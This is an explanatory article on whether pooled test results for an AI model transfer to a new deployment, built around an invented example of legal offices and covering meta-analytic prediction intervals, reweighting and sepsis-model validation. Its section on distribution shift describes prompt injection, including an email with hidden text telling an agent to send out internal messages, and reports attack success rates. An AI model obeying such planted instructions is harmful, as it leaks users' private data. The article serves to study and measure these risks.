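# Pooled validation evidence for AI systems and whether it transfers to new deployments

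## What a validation result claims, and what pooling adds

Pooled validation evidence combines test results for one AI system from several settings to support a claim about settings where nobody has tested it. Validation here means checking that a system does a given job well enough to rely on. Many organisations now build on the same few commercial models, so their tests overlap. If a dozen law firms have already tested a model, the next one would like to use their results and skip most of the work. Whether it can do so depends on what the earlier tests measured and how far the new setting differs from the old ones.

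Much of the difficulty comes from the difference between a model and a system. The model is the trained network, usually a large language model. The system is the product an organisation builds around it, with its own data, filters and tools. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that makes things up. On its own, the model may invent a historical fact. Inside a customer-service chatbot, it may invent a refund policy, and with permission to act, it may pay out the wrong refund. A model's deployment context is everything around it in use: the task, the inputs and the people who write them, the instructions, tools, permissions, safeguards, users and possible attackers. Two organisations can run the same model in very different contexts.

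### Thirteen legal offices

In an invented example, twelve legal offices use the same model to sort documents. A clerk uploads a document, and the model either puts it in one of eight categories (contract, court filing, invoice and so on) or marks it "unclear" and leaves it to the clerk. To test the model, each office takes 200 documents from its closed cases, has a lawyer sort them by hand and compares the lawyer's categories with the model's. Of the 2,400 documents across all offices, the model sorts 2,280 correctly, marks 72 as unclear and gets 48 (2%) wrong. The offices had agreed beforehand to accept no more than 3% wrong.

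A thirteenth office adopts the model. It connects the model to its incoming email, so messages and attachments reach the model without going through a clerk. It also lets the model reply to confirm receipt, ask for a missing page, or send a document to the person who requested it. The managing partner sees a 2% error rate across twelve offices much like hers and wonders whether she needs to test anything.

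### The parts of the claim

"2% wrong" is shorthand for a longer claim. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. On this view, validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. Good arithmetic scores may justify using a model as a calculator but still be poor evidence that it is intelligent. For a deployment decision, it helps to split the claim into six parts.

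| Part of the claim | The twelve offices | The thirteenth office |
|---|---|---|
| System and configuration | The model with a fixed instruction and no tools | The same model with a new instruction, access to the mailbox and a tool that sends email |
| Task | Choose a category or mark the document unclear | Sort, decide whether to reply, write the reply and send it |
| Input population | Documents that staff picked from closed cases | Whatever arrives, from anyone |
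| Threat model | None: the offices assumed that no author was trying to mislead the model | Anyone with the address can write to the model, as often as they like, and may want client papers |
| Metric | Share of documents in the wrong category | The same share, plus wrong replies and successful attacks |
| Threshold | At most 3% wrong | At most 3% wrong for sorting; for client papers sent to a stranger, perhaps none at all |

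Only the model stays the same in the new deployment. It may well sort ordinary attachments as it did in the twelve offices, but the results from those offices don't cover replies, because the model could not send any there.

The threat model is the easiest part to leave blank. It consists of the stated assumptions about who attacks, what they want, what they can reach and how many attempts they get. A test of ordinary accuracy doesn't need one, and the gap goes unnoticed until an office opens the system to strangers.

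Thresholds also depend on the context. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable regardless of the system's overall performance, and to set other thresholds by comparison, for instance with an earlier version or with human performance. Misfiled invoices can be judged by comparison, but sending a settlement draft to the wrong inbox is probably unacceptable regardless of the system's average performance over 2,400 sorted documents.

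The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators fix the purpose of a test and define what it measures before running it. It also calls for external validity, meaning that results under test conditions hold in real use, and therefore recommends making test conditions as close to that use as is practical.

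### What can differ, and the words for it

A distribution shift is a difference between testing and use, either in the inputs or in which answers are correct for them. The twelve offices tested clean documents from finished cases, but the thirteenth will receive phone photographs of leases and half a contract pasted into a message, so the inputs shift. The correct answers shift, even for identical documents, if the thirteenth office files engagement letters under "correspondence" and the others file them under "contract".

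A model abstains when it declines to answer because it cannot or should not. Across the twelve offices, the model marked 72 of the 2,400 documents "unclear", an abstention rate of 3%. A conditional abstention rate is the abstention rate within one class of input. If 100 of those documents were illegible scans and the model marked 60 of them "unclear", its abstention rate on illegible scans would be 60%.

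A surface is a kind of environment, such as coding or email, in which an agent (a model that uses tools and carries out tasks) receives outside content and acts. Attack success rates can vary widely between surfaces. VentureBeat reported test results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since superseded. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts at one kind of attack failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface, the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Both figures are for the model without safeguards, which are components outside a model, such as input detectors and action filters, that block or limit harm.

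The attack was prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make a model serve them instead of its user by planting an instruction in content the model processes. The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, gives an example close to the thirteenth office's situation. Someone asks an agent to summarise an email that contains hidden text instructing the agent to send out all recent internal messages. Anthropic considers such attacks especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, as the thirteenth office's model now can.

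Testers measure resistance to these attacks with the attack success rate, or ASR. Attempt-level ASR is the share of all attempts that succeed, while scenario-level ASR is the share of test scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once. The two can differ widely. In the coding tests of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, with the model set to reason at length before acting, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), but they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%). On computer use, where the model works through a graphical interface, Anthropic found almost the same attempt-level rate, 0.54%, but every success fell in a single scenario out of 14 (7%). An office that compared only the attempt-level rates would conclude that the two surfaces are equally safe. The scenario-level rates are more useful for estimating how many of its tasks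 a persistent attacker could eventually break, though 14 scenarios is a small sample.

Each rate also depends on its threat model. Anthropic calls its own threat model "deliberately permissive" because the attacker could optimise directly against the test scenarios and try many times, which real attackers usually cannot do.

### Why organisations want to pool

In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, published a study that resembles the legal example. It used more than 500 sample tasks, each with criteria for a correct answer, from eight law firms. The firms pooled their test material largely to save money. A firm that compares legal AI products on its own has to run long pilots side by side, which few firms besides the largest can afford, and even those cannot keep repeating the pilots as products change. Vals AI ran the tests centrally, whereas each of the twelve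 offices in the example ran its own.

Even so, each task had few questions. The study had only 30 for data extraction, which means finding and copying out specific passages, and a single firm's share of those would support hardly any conclusions. Pooled results also age while people compile them. A follow-up on legal research, published in October 2025, used tests run in July, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* predicted that vendors would object to the delay.

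The statistical reason for pooling is that small samples often miss rare failures. Suppose the model files a confidential letter among the papers going to the other side once in 500 documents. An office that tests 200 documents has a 67% chance of missing this failure (0.998 multiplied by itself 200 times). Across 2,400 pooled documents, that chance falls below 1%, which no office could achieve with its own sample.

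Pooling makes the fault easier to find, but it doesn't show where the fault will occur next. The calculation assumes that the rate is the same in every office. A fault that affects 2.4% of documents in one office, say the one that handles patents, and none in the other eleven also averages one in 500. That average would be far too low for a thirteenth office that handles patents and too high for one that doesn't.

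### What exists for sharing results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest effort to store results in one place, a public repository with a common format for its records. Each record has up to five blocks: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores and, optionally, the individual outputs. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results. IBM Research, one of the project's partners, estimates in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000. That estimate excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which cost far more.

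Five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems, so the most evidence is available for the commercial models that an office is likely to buy. Information about context is much sparser. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of rows gave no usable information on which platform had served the model. These details matter because even the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its actions, can change the score on a nominally identical test. None of the five blocks is for the threat model, either. That omission matters little for a multiple-choice science test, but an attack success rate is close to uninterpretable without a threat model.

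*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer to this repository to help people read its results. Each card joins a result to documentation of the benchmark and the model, and shows whether someone else could re-run the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether it is comparable with others. The cards were applied to roughly 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed for a re-run was missing. For agents, the fields for the evaluation's plan and limits were always empty.

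A result can be correct even if a field is missing, but the gap stops a newcomer from checking whether the test resembled her own setting. The most relevant finding for pooling is that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so nearly every result in the public record lacks a second tester's result to combine with it.

Governments have so far shared methods more than results. NAAIMES's *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on the network's third joint exercise, led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, in which members tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise was meant to improve shared testing methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Shared methods should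 make later results easier to combine, but they do not yet provide evidence about any office's system. The network's best-practice document excludes adversarial testing and agents, the two things the thirteenth office most needs. Members agree that evaluators should test whole systems, but how to do so was still an open question in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the network's discussions from February 2026.

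*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) presents a British civil service framework that sets a minimum baseline of testing for public bodies. Departments adapt the baseline to their needs and improve it with what they learn. Here too, departments share a method, but each still tests in conditions that reflect its own use, and tests again whenever the model or the data changes.

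Practice in companies looks similar. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a Singaporean pilot that matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's main report, *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), found that participants most often used tests specific to their own case. They rarely used off-the-shelf test sets, except to check content safety in applications open to the public. This is evidence only of what careful deployers trust, because nobody in the pilot checked whether results from elsewhere would have predicted their own.

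The managing partner needs that check to learn which properties a result from elsewhere can predict at her firm. She has to ask separately about the share of documents sorted wrongly, the share marked "unclear" and the chance that a stranger's email gets a client's papers sent out, because results from elsewhere might predict one of these and not the others.

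## The statistics of predicting a new deployment from earlier ones

The twelve legal offices reported a single combined error rate of 2% of documents. A thirteenth office that wants to predict its own rate also needs to know how much the twelve differed, since their 48 errors could be four in each office or all in one. Medical statisticians are familiar with this problem because they combine trials from different hospitals to predict what a treatment will do in the next hospital. Their methods apply fairly directly to AI tests, with a site in place of a trial and an error rate in place of a treatment effect.

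### Complete, partial and no pooling

Complete pooling combines the documents from all sites and computes one error rate, as if every site had the same true rate. A site's true rate is the one it would find if it could test unlimited documents of the kind it handles. With no pooling, each site relies on its own results. A site that finds a 10% error rate in 400 documents can then place its true rate only between about 7% and 13%, and a site that has tested nothing learns nothing from the others. Partial pooling estimates each site's rate partly from its own results and partly from the other sites' results, giving the others more weight when the sites resemble one another.

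Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that complete pooling is rarely defensible in medicine and the social sciences. Complete pooling suits repeated measurements of a physical constant. But studies of people differ in whom they recruit, what they do to participants and what they record, and deployments of an AI model differ in at least as many ways.

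Partial pooling usually relies on a random-effects model, which has two layers:

- Each site's true rate θ comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ².
- The rate a site observes comes from a normal distribution around its own θ, with variance σ².

The first layer is the between-context variance, τ², which measures how much sites really differ. More testing at the existing sites does not reduce it. The second layer is sampling noise, with variance σ², which shrinks as a site tests more documents. If τ² is zero, partial pooling becomes complete pooling. If τ² is very large, each site's estimate relies almost entirely on its own result. When all sites have the same sampling noise, the best estimate for a site gives a weight of σ²/(σ² + τ²) to the average across sites and the rest to the site's own result.

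To say anything about a new site, the analyst also has to assume that it is exchangeable with the old ones. This means that before seeing any results, nobody has grounds to expect a higher rate at one site than at another. The sites don't have to be a random sample. Higgins and colleagues treat exchangeability as a judgement that the sites are similar but not identical, and that judgement is wrong once somebody knows of a feature likely to affect the rate. The managing partner of the thirteenth office knows of one, because her documents arrive from strangers by email. She could still assume exchangeability among sites that share this feature, if the pool contained any.

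*Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* points out that exchangeability in a meta-analysis cannot be verified directly. Pooled data can show how much the earlier deployments differ from one another, but judging whether a new deployment belongs with them requires knowledge of that deployment.

### Two groups with the same average

Suppose five sites each test 400 documents and find error rates of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10%. Five other sites, also with 400 documents each, find 2, 3, 4, 5 and 26%. Each group found 160 errors in 2,000 documents, so complete pooling gives both groups an average of 8% with the same 95% confidence interval.

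| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates at the five sites | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10% | 2, 3, 4, 5, 26% |
| Average | 8% | 8% |
| Naive 95% interval for the average | 6.8 to 9.2% | 6.8 to 9.2% |
| Estimated standard deviation between sites (τ) | 0.8 points | 10 points |
| 95% prediction interval for a new site, computed on percentages | 4.6 to 11.4% | −27 to 43% |
| The same, computed on the logit scale | 5.0 to 12.1% | 0.1 to 70% |

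A prediction interval gives a range for the true rate at a new site, whereas the naive interval only locates the average, and only on the assumption that all sites share one rate. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed the version that most analysts use:

average ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of sites. For five sites it is 3.18 rather than the usual 1.96, because five sites give only a rough estimate of τ.

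In group A, the five rates have a variance of 2.5 (in squared percentage points). Sampling noise in 400 documents accounts for about 1.8 of that, which leaves roughly 0.7 for τ². The average has a variance of 2.5/5 = 0.5, so the interval is 8 ± 3.18 × √(0.5 + 0.67), or 8 ± 3.4. In group B, the rates have a variance of 102.5, and noise accounts for less than 2 of it. The same steps give 8 ± 35, which is too wide to be a useful prediction.

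The difference also affects how far the estimate for each existing site should move toward the group average. In group A, the weight on the average is 0.73, so the estimate for the site that found 10% should drop to about 8.5%. In group B, the weight is under 0.02, so the estimate for the site that found 26% moves only to 25.7%.

Suppose a new site will accept an error rate of at most 10%. The naive interval has an upper limit of 9.2% in both groups, so someone who read it as a forecast would approve the system. Under the random-effects model on the logit scale, the chance that a new site's true error rate exceeds 10% is about 9% in group A and 29% in group B.

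Testing more documents at the same sites wouldn't necessarily make the prediction more precise. If group A's sites had each tested 40,000 documents and found the same rates, the naive interval would shrink to 7.9 to 8.1%, but the prediction interval would widen to about 2.5 to 13.5%, because noise could no longer explain any of the spread. Adding sites would be more useful for prediction. With twenty sites and the same spread as the original group A, the prediction interval would narrow to about 6.1 to 9.9%.

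### Why the logit scale is better

Group B's interval extends down to −27%, but a site's error rate cannot be negative. The usual solution is to calculate the interval on the logit scale and convert the result back to a rate. The logit of a rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which goes from minus infinity to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1. *Efficacy and safety of telitacicept in adults with systemic lupus erythematosus*, a clinical meta-analysis, uses the logit scale because the converted predictions always stay between 0 and 100%.

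The intervals also become asymmetric, which is appropriate because a site with a true rate near 5% has far more room to do worse than to do better. In group A, the change of scale moves the limits only slightly, to 5.0% and 12.1%. In group B, it gives an interval of 0.1% to 70%, which contains only possible rates but is still too wide to be useful. The centre of group B's interval also moves from 8% to 5.2%, because the average logit describes a typical site rather than the average over all documents, and one bad site raises it less.

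Changing the scale cannot fix a poor description of the sites. Group B looks more like four ordinary sites and one with its own problem than five draws from one bell curve. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* found that a common measure of how well medical prediction models separate patients could remain skewed across studies even after the logit transformation.

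### How far to trust an interval from five sites

The standard formula treats a single estimate of τ² as correct, but five sites are too few to estimate it precisely. If all the sites in group A had a true rate of exactly 8%, the rates observed in samples of 400 would still vary at least as much as the actual results did about one time in four. So τ could be zero or several times the estimate.

Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, simulated 5,000 meta-analyses for each of a range of conditions and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the next study's true effect. Coverage for conventional intervals was well below 95%, and lowest with five studies and small to moderate between-study variance. Group A fits that description, so its interval of 4.6 to 11.4% is probably too narrow.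 Noma and Schwarzer's method draws many plausible values of τ² instead of using a single estimate, then draws a mean and a future effect for each value. Its coverage was closer to 95% or slightly above it, but its intervals were somewhat wider.

A method for computing 95% prediction intervals can be right on average and still mislead in a particular case. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, found that with few studies, most intervals cover nearly all the true effects, while a minority cover much less and bring the average down to about 95%. A reader with one published interval cannot tell which kind it is. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues also see no convincing theoretical basis for the K − 2 degrees of freedom. Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence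 distributions and Edgington's method*, add that symmetric intervals tend to perform badly when the effects are skewed. Their method allows asymmetric intervals, and in their simulations it typically reached its nominal coverage with more than three studies.

The naive interval is narrower still, so none of this justifies going back to it. In medicine, the two kinds of interval often support different conclusions. Kronthaler and Held cite an analysis of random-effects meta-analyses from the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical reviews. In about 70% of those whose confidence interval showed a non-zero average effect, the prediction interval still allowed for no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction, in a future study. Noma and Schwarzer work through two examples with six trials each. In one, intravenous iron helped heart-failure patients on average, but every prediction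 interval included no benefit. In the other, which examined a class of blood thinners given to prevent stroke, every prediction interval was entirely on the side of benefit.

### Reweighting by the new site's inputs

Group B looks hopeless only until someone finds out why one site's error rate was 26%. Suppose the sites check their documents and find that the model gets about 1% of typed documents wrong and about 51% of handwritten ones. Handwritten documents made up 2, 4, 6 and 8% of the total at the first four sites and 50% at the fifth. These shares account for all five error rates. At the fifth site, for example, half the documents had an error rate of 1% and half had a rate of 51%, which averages to 26%.

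A new site can then predict its own rate from its own mix:

rate at the new site = sum over types of (share of the type at the new site × error rate for the type at the old sites)

For a site where 30% of documents are handwritten, the prediction is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 51% = 16%. For a site with none, it is 1%. The pooled average of 8% would be badly wrong for both. The new site needs only to count its handwritten documents, which is much less work than having a lawyer determine the correct category for each. The same calculation works for an abstention rate.

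This is a simple case of a transport formula. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed the general theory for causal effects, such as what a treatment tested in one city would do in another. They complain that researchers list "threats" to generalisation but rarely state the assumptions that would justify it. They use diagrams to mark where two populations may differ, and rules to work out whether a result can be transferred between them. Sometimes the result transfers unchanged, and sometimes it needs reweighting by data from the target population, as *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) illustrates. No result can be transferred if the target population is arbitrary or drastically different.

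In the sorting example, predicting the new site's errors from earlier results requires only that each document type have the same error rate there as at the old sites. This condition fails if "handwritten" covers neat forms at one site and a doctor's notes at another, or if the new site files the same letters under a different category. The new site can check with a small test of each type. If the old rate applies, fifty handwritten documents should produce about 25 errors, so a count of 10 or 40 would show that it doesn't.

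Reweighting also requires that each type of input occurred at the old sites. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes the equivalent gap in hiring, where employers observe job performance mainly for the people they hired and so learn little about those they used to turn away. A milder version of the problem arises when a type is present but most of its examples come from few sites. In group B, 200 of the 280 handwritten documents came from one site, so the 51% is close to being that site's result, and the pool contains almost no information on how much the rate for handwriting varies between sites. Reweighting removes the part of τ² that comes from the mix of inputs, but the prediction interval must still include the rest.

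Language-model benchmarks usually ignore how often each task comes up in a deployment. Many weight their tasks equally, which matches actual use only by chance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes weighting each task by its share of actual use instead. For broad collections of unusual tasks, it suggests keeping a separate score and weighting it by the estimated share of such requests. A new deployer could do this with any pool that stores results by type of input.

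### When nobody has seen a failure

The pooled count of the worst failures is often zero, and then the usual formulas don't work. A site with no failures in 400 documents has an estimated rate of 0%, an estimated standard error of zero and an undefined logit.

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent documents is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore below 3/n, which is 0.75% for 400 documents and 0.15% for 2,000. A firm that wants to show a rate below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 documents without a failure.

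The calculation treats the documents as independent draws with a common failure rate. Suppose that failures depend on something about the site, such as an unusual filing system, and that the fault would appear within the first 400 documents at any site that has it. Then five clean sites count as five observations rather than 2,000. The exact formula with n = 5 gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of sites with the fault. If the share were that high, five clean sites in a row would still occur one time in twenty. Twelve clean sites lower the limit only to 22%.

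A newcomer who hears only that the failure rate is below 0.15% will overestimate what five clean sites have shown.

### Dependence among test questions and harnesses

Test questions can depend on one another, as documents from one site do. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) examined 15 sets of prompts from popular benchmarks and found that the prompts in every set clustered by meaning. Security tests are an obvious case, since testers often write many variants of one known attack. A model that resists the first variant will probably resist the next twenty, so those twenty add little information.

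Their remedy is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which is similar to a random-effects model but starts from a prior distribution for each unknown quantity. It groups prompts by similarity, treats the number of groups as unknown and gives the prompts within a group a common success rate. The possible groupings range from a single group (complete pooling) to one group per prompt (no pooling). On four sets of attack prompts, the usual methods overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the upper end, 2,000 prompts without a failure would count as about 360 independent samples, which would raise the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate from 0.15% to 0.8%.

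The correction can also change how two models compare. On one of the sets, their plain averages were 31% and 21%, but their clustered estimates were 26% and 24%. Llewellyn and colleagues tested only two small, older models, so the exact factors may not hold for current ones. The clustering, however, is a property of the prompts and doesn't depend on which model answers them. The clustered estimate weights every group equally, and a deployment's inputs may not match those weights or the benchmark's.

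Related methods help when a pool has many categories and few results in each. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies partial pooling to related subject areas within a test. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on small area estimation, which survey statisticians developed for large surveys with few respondents in each district. The estimate for a sparse category uses results from the other categories, so its accuracy depends on the assumption that the categories are related.

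Official guidance has begun to take up the same distinctions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Estimates of generalised accuracy have wider intervals because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of the questions its writers might have asked. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work.

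The report recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the variation between questions and the variation between repeated answers to one question, usually on a scale such as the logit. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the tables, they answered any given question more consistently, but their results differed more from question to question. Writing new table questions would therefore improve the estimate more than repeating the old ones. Generalised accuracy still refers to questions like those in the benchmark, and the thirteenth office's inputs may be different.

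*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to the harness, using about 30,000 runs of AI agents on 22 benchmarks. It measures reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things compared. Rankings of complete systems (a model together with its harness) had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of models across harnesses had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.1, because it was limited by the small number of harnesses, and many models had run in only one.

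Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability of model rankings across diverse tasks from 0.44 to 0.75. A model can keep its place in a ranking while its error rate doubles, so these figures, if anything, overstate how reliably an error rate would transfer. Rankings don't always transfer either. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

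### Offline tests in place of live trials

A pool of test results may predict other test results well and still fail to predict what happens in use. Software companies face this problem whenever they change a product. They can run an offline evaluation, which scores the new version on stored tasks, or a live trial (an A/B test), which gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares their outcomes with those of other users. Offline evaluation is faster and cheaper. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works out when it can replace the live trial.

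Offline evaluations are usually validated by checking that their scores agree with human judgement of individual answers. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, shows that a company also needs to know whether *changes* in the offline score have predicted *changes* in the live outcome, over many past modifications of the same kind. He says the paper's strongest assumption is that those past modifications and the next one are exchangeable. He first removes sampling noise from both the offline and live changes, since noise makes a real relationship look weak, and then derives two thresholds. Modifications that score above the upper threshold go straight to users, those below the lower one are dropped, and the rest go to a live trial.

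His illustration is a customer-support agent with 200 past changes and a fairly strong relationship between offline scores and live results. If the company tolerates a 10% risk of releasing a change that does no good or does harm, the offline score has to improve by at least 2.9 percentage points before the company can skip the live trial. About 14% of changes meet that threshold and 6% fall below the lower one, so four out of five still need a trial.

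Careless pooling can make the relationship look stronger than it is. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change in which the offline score does not predict the live outcome within either class. Because the classes have different averages, the combined data have a squared correlation of 0.81. Similarly, if large law offices had both better test scores and fewer complaints, test scores would seem to predict complaints in the pooled data, even if they predicted nothing among offices of the same size.

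He also tried the method on real data from 183 headline experiments at the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how informative each headline was, and the live outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The squared correlation between the two, corrected for noise, was 0.02. The method required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every headline to a live trial. Informativeness was deliberately chosen as a poor proxy for clicks, so the result can't be used to judge offline evaluation in general. It does show that measuring the wrong thing precisely doesn't help, and that the method can detect a poor proxy and avoid relying on it.

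Better tests may close only part of the gap between benchmark results and results in use. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) compares benchmark results with a randomised trial of actual use. Around half of the difference came from assumptions about outcomes, which even a well-designed benchmark does not test.

For pooled validation, the equivalent of Schultzberg's record would be a list of earlier newcomers, with the rate predicted from the pool for each and the rate each then measured. A few dozen such pairs would test the pool more severely than any calculation from its own members. The list would also need new pairs over time. Once a company releases changes on offline scores alone, it stops observing how those changes turn out, and the relationship between scores and outcomes can weaken unnoticed. Schultzberg proposes sending a random fraction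 of the changes to a live trial anyway. Offices that rely on the pool could likewise test a random sample of their own documents and report the results.

### Inputs that somebody chooses

All of these methods treat the next input as a random draw. In the random-effects model, the new site's rate comes from the same distribution as the old sites' rates. In the transport formula, the new site's documents arrive in some stable mix, and in the rule of three, each document fails or succeeds independently of the others. A sender who wants the system to fail chooses the input deliberately, so it is not a random draw.

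An attacker who chooses the documents also chooses the weights in the transport formula. Instead of sending 70% typed and 30% handwritten documents, he can send only the type the model fails on most often, or a type that no site has ever tested, and he can try again if his first attempt doesn't work. The relevant failure rate is then the rate for the worst type he can find, not the average over types. A clean record doesn't rule out such an input, because the rule of three only limits how often failures occur among ordinary documents. A model could process 2,000 ordinary documents without a failure and still fail every time it reads a particular sentence that nobody has had a reason to write.

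Exchangeability also fails, because attackers pick their targets. Analysts could treat attack rates at different sites as draws from one distribution if attackers were spread over the sites by chance, but an office that holds valuable papers will attract different attackers from one that doesn't. In group B, anyone who has noticed the trouble with handwriting can expect a 51% failure rate at all five sites, including the one that measured 2%.

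## How instructions, settings and ordinary inputs change a model's behaviour

Results can differ between deployments even if nobody attacks them. The new deployment may receive different inputs, or the organisation may give the model different instructions and settings. The company that runs the model may also send some requests to another model, so two customers of the same product can get answers from different models.

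### The inputs change

The probability of meeting an input x with right answer y is P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), and a distribution shift can change either factor. If only P(x) changes, as with the handwritten documents, the new site can reweight the old results. If P(y | x) changes, as with the engagement letters filed under "correspondence", counting incoming documents won't reveal the change, so somebody has to check the model's answers.

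Hospitals ran into these problems with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Such models are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside tests covering more than 900,000 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, with sampling noise explaining almost none of the variation between sites. Individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

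In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name some likely causes. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the link between an order (x) and sepsis (y) changes with how freely a hospital's doctors prescribe. The developer had also checked predictions against non-clinical outcome labels, so "sepsis" was defined differently in the outside tests.

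Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At each health system, they set the alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
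| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off an alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC was good at every site and close to the 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The thresholds transferred much less well. A hospital that used Emory's threshold on Michigan's patients would have caught fewer than its target of 60%. Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, which may be one reason the scores aren't on the same scale.

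The difference in the last row comes from the false-alarm rate, not from how common sepsis is. At Michigan, 13% of alarms were right, because patients without sepsis set off the alarm four times as often as at MetroHealth. With MetroHealth's false-alarm rate and Michigan's share of sepsis cases, 39% would have been right: 0.6 × 0.041 / (0.6 × 0.041 + 0.04 × 0.959). Longer stays may partly explain Michigan's higher rate. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median visit had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, so a Michigan patient had many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

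However, the second version beat the first at all four sites and at every threshold. A fifth hospital could reasonably have relied on that comparison to choose between the versions, but it would still have needed to find its own threshold and measure what share of its alarms were correct.

Language models that do better on familiar inputs usually do better on unfamiliar ones too, so scores on two unfamiliar test sets will correlate merely because strong models do well on both. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore predicts each unfamiliar score from the familiar one and correlates only the differences between the predicted and actual scores. Pooled validation evidence needs the same caution. If a model did well at one office with old scans and another with foreign contracts, that may reflect general competence. It would be a decent reason to expect competence at a third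 office, but weak evidence that the model copes especially well with unusual documents.

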